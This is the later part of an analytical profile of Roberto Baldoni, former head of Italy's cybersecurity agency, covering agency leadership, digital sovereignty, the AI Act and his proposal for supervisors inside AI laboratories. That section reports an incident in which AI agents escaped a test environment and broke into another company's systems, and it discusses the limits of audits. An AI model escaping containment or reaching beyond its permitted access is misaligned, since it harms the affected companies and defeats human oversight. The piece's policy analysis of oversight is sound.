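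The reason Baldoni left is much less certain. His home page gives only the month of his departure. The most specific explanation came from ministers who told a national newspaper anonymously that Baldoni had not been agreeing the agency's strategic direction with Mantovano, and that Mantovano thought him still too close to Gabrielli. These ministers were in a position to know, but they were annoyed that Mantovano had chosen a successor without consulting them, so they had a reason to present the affair as his doing. Terzogiornale went further and gave its opinion that Mantovano was seeking direct control of the agency, but it did not report him saying so. No one ever confirmed whether Mantovano asked for the resignation or Baldoni offered it first.

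The official papers show no sign of a dispute. In November 2022, less than four months before the resignation, Meloni sent Parliament the report on the agency's first year. It describes the direct line between the director general and the government as a winning choice that allowed quick decisions. Mantovano later wrote, in a preface to another report, that the agency had made an important contribution as soon as it began operating. Such texts are usually courteous, and neither is about Baldoni personally, but they make it harder to argue that the government thought the agency had failed.

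Unlike Baldoni, Frattasi did not have a background in computing. He was 66, had a law degree and had made his career as a prefect, an official who represents the central government in a province. He was prefect of Rome when he was appointed. Before that he had been chief of staff to an interior minister, and had run the fire and rescue department and the agency that manages property confiscated from organised crime. He knew government and emergency response well. COPASIR questioned him on 18 April 2023, according to the Camera dei deputati (2023).

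Frattasi also resigned early, in May 2026, almost a year before his term ended, for what he called personal reasons. Startmag's *Who is Andrea Quacivi, the new head of the Cybersecurity Agency* describes long-rumoured tension between him and Mantovano, and adds that the government had not much appreciated Baldoni. Frattasi's successor, Andrea Quacivi, is a former chief executive of Sogei and has been in office since June, according to Zazoom's *Parla il capo dell' Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale* (2026). If the press accounts are right, two directors with almost nothing in common fell out with the same undersecretary, which would suggest that the problem lay as much in how the post is set up as in Baldoni. The director general runs an agency with its own budget and rules, but depends on the confidence of one or two people in the prime minister's office.

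### The agency against its founding plan

| | Plan | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 800 by 2027, according to Baldoni | 422 at the end of 2025, with a ceiling of 669 from 2026 |
| Annual funding | €110 million in 2027, according to Baldoni | €109.4 million in 2025, rising to €135.2 million in 2027 |
| Strategy | 82 measures by the end of 2026 | 60 achieved and 22 under way at the end of 2025 |

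Funding has exceeded the plan Baldoni describes, but recruitment has fallen well behind it. The ACN finished 2024 with a surplus of €24.4 million, which it set aside for investment, so it seems to have more trouble finding staff than paying them. In 2025 it hired 75 people through public competitions and opened new ones for 158 posts. Even if it fills them all and nobody leaves, it will have only 580 staff. Meanwhile, its duties have grown to include enforcing NIS2 and supervising part of the market for AI systems.

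According to Startmag, the newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano alleged in 2025 that the agency had given well-paid jobs to relatives and friends of politicians and senior officials, and that the people hired often lacked suitable qualifications.

The strategy results look good overall, although the ACN is judging a plan that it wrote and coordinates. It counts a measure as achieved once it reaches the objective, even if work continues. The agency has achieved all eight measures on international and domestic cooperation and six of the seven on keeping the law up to date. It has achieved only three of the eight on national cyber services, the area closest to HyperSOC, and one of the five on protecting national infrastructure.

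## Digital sovereignty, trusted technologies and AI oversight, since 2023

After leaving the ACN, Baldoni published at least ten opinion pieces in the newspaper La Repubblica between May and December 2023, on subjects including AI rules, quantum-safe cryptography and the rivalry between the United States and China. He then published two books, *Charting Digital Sovereignty* through Amazon in 2024 and *Sovranità digitale* with Il Mulino in April 2025.

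He also returned to government work, as senior adviser on technology and cybersecurity to Italy's ambassador in Washington. His start date is unclear, because his home page stops at March 2023 and CEPA gives his title without a date. He held the post by April 2026, when the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Washington, U.S.- Italy Dialogue on Trusted Technologies for Democracies* (2026) named him as an adviser to the embassy. The ambassador, Marco Peronaci, came from NATO. The cabinet chose him in June 2025, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *From NATO to Washington, Marco Peronaci is the new Italian ambassador* listed US tariffs and rearmament as his first tasks.

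### The Italy–US dialogues

The most visible part of Baldoni's work there is a series of conferences on "trusted technologies", his term for technology from suppliers that customers can audit and take to court in a democracy. He coordinates the series, according to Decode39's *America's new tech doctrine is built around allies*. The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy at Purdue University and the Italian cybersecurity foundation SERICS helped start it. They held the first conference on 13 November 2025 in Rome, under the embassy's auspices (Krach Institute, 2025).

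The embassy hosted the second on 28 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, attended, as did officials from the European Commission and the ACN. Baldoni presented a white paper, *Technology Must Advance Freedom*. The ministry calls it his, but Baldoni, deGarmo and Khodorkovsky wrote it together and summarised it in Newsweek that month (*Freedom vs. Control*, 2026).

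The third dialogue, in October 2026, drew 90 companies and launched an Italy–US accelerator for trusted technologies. For 18 months, until about April 2028, the accelerator will connect Italian and American companies, universities and investors in AI and advanced technologies, energy, and life sciences. Italian Network's *RICERCA SCIENTIFICA ITALIANA* (2026) credits Baldoni with helping to develop the event, but mentions no budget or targets for the accelerator.

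Baldoni writes his articles in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the embassy. *The New AI Doctrine*, a July 2026 Newsweek article by Baldoni and Khodorkovsky, states that the views are the writer's own, and its byline lists only Baldoni's former posts. In practice, his views are close to the embassy's. Peronaci opened the April dialogue by saying that "no democracy can secure the technological future alone", and Baldoni told the Italian Senate almost the same thing.

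### What digital sovereignty requires

In *Sovereignty in the digital era*, Baldoni and Di Luna (2025) define digital sovereignty as a government's right to manage its national cyberspace, including the wealth people create there, the networks and critical infrastructure, and the data of citizens and businesses. A country that loses this control loses some of its freedom to make political decisions without outside pressure.

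The right is worth little if the technology stops working or the supplier withdraws it. Baldoni and Di Luna therefore consider continuous access to dependable, up-to-date technology necessary for sovereignty. They list ten essential capabilities: the design, manufacture and packaging of chips, satellite constellations, internet equipment, mobile networks, operating systems, cloud computing, AI and cybersecurity.

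Dependability was already the subject of Baldoni's early research, but here it covers people and companies as well as machines. The technology must be reliable, unlike the widely used network management program SolarWinds in 2020, when attackers hid malicious code in its updates. The staff must be honest, and there must be enough of them. The companies in the supply chain must also be trustworthy, which depends on the buyer. The United States trusts Microsoft as a supplier, for example, but China does not.

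Access can fail even when the technology is sound. Droughts in Taiwan and storms in Texas have cut chip production. Governments ban exports, as the United States has done with advanced AI chips for China, and foreign rivals buy up important companies. When only a few suppliers serve the whole world, one mistake spreads widely. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted more than 8 million computers. Sometimes a single person can deny access. Baldoni and Di Luna cite Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink's satellite coverage for a Ukrainian operation against the Russian fleet in Crimea.

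A country can protect itself against some of these risks more easily than others. If it doesn't trust a cloud provider, it can encrypt its data so that the provider can't read them, but encryption doesn't help if the provider cuts off the service.

The main protection against that is having several suppliers. Ideally, a country would be home to several global ones. If it has none, Baldoni and Di Luna consider it crucial to have at least one advanced regional supplier with a trusted supply chain. A country that must rely entirely on foreign companies should use more than one and employ enough experts in government to supervise them. Otherwise it becomes subordinate to those companies and, through them, to their governments.

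| | Domestic suppliers | Main tools | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong in nearly all ten areas | About $500 billion in public incentives, export bans, power to block foreign takeovers | No significant maker of mobile network equipment |
| China | Present in nearly every area, often serving mainly the home market | All-domestic supply chains, bans on some foreign chips and software, education planned around industry | Little access to the most advanced AI chips |
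| European Union | Two global leaders in telecoms equipment, Nokia and Ericsson, but no significant supplier of operating systems or chip packaging | Regulation, competition law, a smaller programme of chip subsidies | Slow decisions, with national security left to each member state |

Baldoni and Di Luna think autocracies find it easier to plan for the long term, because their governments are stable and decide centrally. But the two also report that China's crackdown on its technology giants cut the sector's market value by more than $1 trillion, so the same central power that can quickly build up an industry can also quickly damage it.

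### The case for trusted interdependence

In Politecnico di Milano's *Digital sovereignty*, an interview, Baldoni compares digital technology with oil, which had fairly simple supply chains in the last century. AI depends on energy, minerals, chips, data centres, telecoms and models, and each of these has its own global supply chain. A political decision in one country can therefore affect an industry on the other side of the world. He told the Senate that no democracy, "including the United States", can manage all this alone (Decode39's *The limits of tech sovereignty in a fragmented world*).

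China is the difficult case for this premise because it is trying to build every layer at home. Baldoni thinks China's vertical integration means that even the United States would risk losing in the long run if democracies went separate ways. So the premise gives democracies a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't prove that a country of China's size can't be self-sufficient.

His next premise is that making everything at home would raise prices, because companies built global supply chains to keep costs down. It might also lower quality, which depends partly on scale. A country that tries to be self-sufficient and fails could end up worse off, because its companies would still need foreign technology to compete and would have no control over it. Baldoni makes an exception for certain areas of national and European security, where he wants supply chains to be as independent as possible.

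For civilian technology, Baldoni concludes that democracies should share their supply chains. He gives the most weight to "contestability", which means that a company building a product around someone else's component must be able to audit the component, challenge the supplier and go to court. This is a more useful test than asking whether a supplier's country has the right values, because a buyer can check whether a contract allows audits.

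Baldoni and Khodorkovsky also want to make trust measurable. They recommend xGTT, a standard for judging a supplier's technical competence and democratic governance, so that partners don't have to start again with every purchase. They cite the Clean Network of 2020 as a precedent, which by their count aligned 60 countries and more than 200 telecoms companies around trusted suppliers of 5G equipment. But they are not neutral judges of xGTT, because the Krach Institute developed it, published the white paper and co-hosts the dialogues, and Khodorkovsky advises the institute's chairman. They say any such standard must be open to independent assessment, and that condition should apply to xGTT too.

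#### When the ally is the problem

Audits and courts protect a buyer from a bad supplier much better than from an allied government. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes how the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, days after launch. The government cited national security, and Anthropic disputed the danger. A European company building on the model could have audited Anthropic thoroughly and still lost access. It might have sued, but an American court would have been deciding a question of American national security.

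Data raise a similar problem. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can obtain a judicial order for data that US cloud companies store abroad, without necessarily telling the government of the country the data belong to. Baldoni and Di Luna say that countries should either prevent such transfers or agree on rules for them. Baldoni had dealt with this problem in his work on Italy's cloud strategy.

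Baldoni's answer to dependence is bargaining power, because the more a country contributes to global supply chains, the harder it is for others to ignore. Europe has some bargaining power, since virtually all major chipmakers need machines from the Dutch company ASML and the United States has no equivalent of Nokia or Ericsson. But Europe would feel a dispute sooner, because a ministry that loses its cloud service has a crisis the same day, while a chipmaker that can't buy new machines can keep using its old ones for some time.

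Baldoni admits that democracies are "deeply divided" and says they should look beyond political cycles. This is the weakest part of his case, because supply chains take many years to build and one election can change how an ally behaves. Decode39 reports that Washington now seems to want each ally to specialise in what it does best, instead of supporting its own national champions. Specialisation is efficient as long as the allies get on, but it makes any dispute between them more damaging.

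Baldoni and Di Luna recommend using several suppliers, at least one of them closer to home. This offers better protection than the advice in the Newsweek article, where Baldoni and Khodorkovsky write that sovereignty will be determined "less by what a nation owns than by what it can trust". Europe can follow both pieces of advice only if it pays for some backup capacity.

The Newsweek article also warns of "private sovereignty", in which technology companies become so dominant that they decide for themselves what counts as trustworthy. Yet it welcomes the Trusted Tech Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon's AWS and Anthropic. Those companies have useful knowledge to contribute, but Baldoni would want others to judge whether they are trustworthy.

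### Criticism of the AI Act

Baldoni blames part of Europe's weakness on its preference for regulation over industry. He and Di Luna note that discussion of the EU's AI Act began in 2019 and the legislative process ended in 2024, with two more years before the rules took full effect. They predicted that the law would be "outdated by 2026", because ChatGPT had changed the field in the meantime. The United States, they note, began its policy discussions in 2023 and had a presidential order the same year. That speed had a drawback, though, since President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

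In the Politecnico interview he gives two more general reasons. He says it is extremely hard to regulate what you do not produce, and just as hard to regulate what you do not understand. He compares what lawmakers added to the Act after ChatGPT to regulating electricity before anyone knew Maxwell's equations, which describe how electric and magnetic fields behave.

He would still keep rules on social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), facial recognition, bias in training data and watermarks for AI-generated content, all of which he says were in an early version of the Act. Most of these rules concern how people use AI or what they put into it, so a government can ban social scoring, for example, without knowing how a model arrives at the score.

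Safety rules have often come before a full theory of the technology they govern. The United States began requiring inspections of steamboat boilers in 1838, before physicists had worked out the laws of thermodynamics. The first law was weak and Congress had to strengthen it in 1852, but it needed better inspection rather than better physics. Drug regulators likewise approve medicines that work in trials even when nobody is sure how they work. Unlike boilers, AI models can acquire new abilities from one year to the next, so a test may soon be out of date, but that is a reason to test more often rather than wait for a theory.

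Baldoni's own record also weakens his first reason. The equipment that Italy screens under the National Security Perimeter often comes from foreign manufacturers. To find flaws in routers, Italy needed laboratories, trained staff and a legal right to demand the equipment, but it didn't need to produce the routers itself.

### Supervisors inside AI laboratories

In September 2026 he applied much the same idea to AI in another Newsweek article. *Supervisione pubblica dentro i laboratori* (Michelin, 2026) describes the proposal. Baldoni starts from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to "pace the frontier", so that AI's capabilities do not grow faster than people's ability to control it. The phrase had appeared in July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow development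 deliberately.

Baldoni doubts that governments can oversee advanced AI with the information they have. Car makers and airlines have long had to deal with public inspectors and accident investigators, but in advanced AI, private companies hold the best models, the computers that run them and most of the expertise. A single test before release is not enough either, because new tools, permissions, memory or contact with other AI agents can change a model's behaviour even if the model itself stays the same.

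He cites a July 2026 incident, also described in LawAI (2026), in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The computer scientist Thorsten Holz makes the same point about information in *Who checks what AI can do?*. Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for reporting such incidents, but observes that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified them.

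Baldoni therefore wants independent supervisors to work inside the laboratories and watch development as it happens. Public authorities would accredit them, and the rules would protect them from retaliation. They would not run the models, and the companies would remain legally responsible for what they build. But the companies would no longer decide alone how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Baldoni considers that a political decision, which private companies have no democratic mandate to make.

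This fits his criticism of the AI Act. If governments can't regulate what they don't understand, they need people in a position to learn. It is also more practical than waiting for an AI equivalent of Maxwell's equations.

#### What the companies have offered

Anthropic had already promised independent evaluators access comparable to that of employees, and Baldoni saw this as a possible trial run. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company announced that it had given such access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential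 information and ask for delays.

These arrangements provide much of the access Baldoni wants, but much less of the public authority. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners answer to a public regulator that can punish the bank, while METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation.

Outside evaluators' access can also be more limited than it sounds. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* criticises AI companies for controlling what these evaluators examine and how reports present the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance for comparing auditing schemes, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks meant to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. Baldoni's plan would need to be near the top of that scale to close the gap he describes.

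Supervisors who spend years inside a company may also come to see things its way, especially if they hope to work there later. Amodei calls it an oversimplification to assume that all regulation ends in such capture, and says it depends on what the rules are (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)). That is reasonable, although he runs one of the companies in question. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* warns that supervisors have a lot of discretion and sometimes little accountability, and concludes that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work. Baldoni's argument about how quickly models change is probably the best reason to think AI meets this condition.

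One alternative is to use inspectors from outside the companies. The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, would have independent experts assess whether companies' safety plans keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that this would create a market for verification and so spread expertise beyond the companies. Outside experts are less likely to grow too close to one company, but they may learn about problems later than someone who works inside it.

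Enforcement is the hardest problem, because a supervisor who finds a danger needs someone with the power to act on it. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitments AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 left audits to their own boards and gave no public authority the power to impose sanctions. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. This partly answers the objection, but the commitments are still voluntary.

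Most of the leading AI laboratories are American, so the United States would probably accredit the supervisors and receive their reports first. Italy would then depend on an ally for information about AI risks as well as for the technology.

### The November 2026 interview

In an interview with Formiche on 28 November 2026 (Rossi (2026), in *L'IA sta cambiando il paradigma della sicurezza*), Baldoni said that he had never seen technology, or the business around it, change so fast in his career as a computer scientist. He thought people's fears deserved honest answers rather than reassurance. He was still optimistic, and pointed to that month's proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a mathematician working with an AI system. He expected similar advances in medicine and energy.

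He was more worried about digital infrastructure, which he called fragile after a run of failures and cyberattacks in the preceding days. He said it was time to "fasten seat belts" because AI was speeding up both software development and attacks on software. He also said democratic institutions needed their own technical experts instead of relying on outside consultants or AI laboratories. He praised the United States for making Kirsten Davies, a cybersecurity professional, its acting national cyber director.
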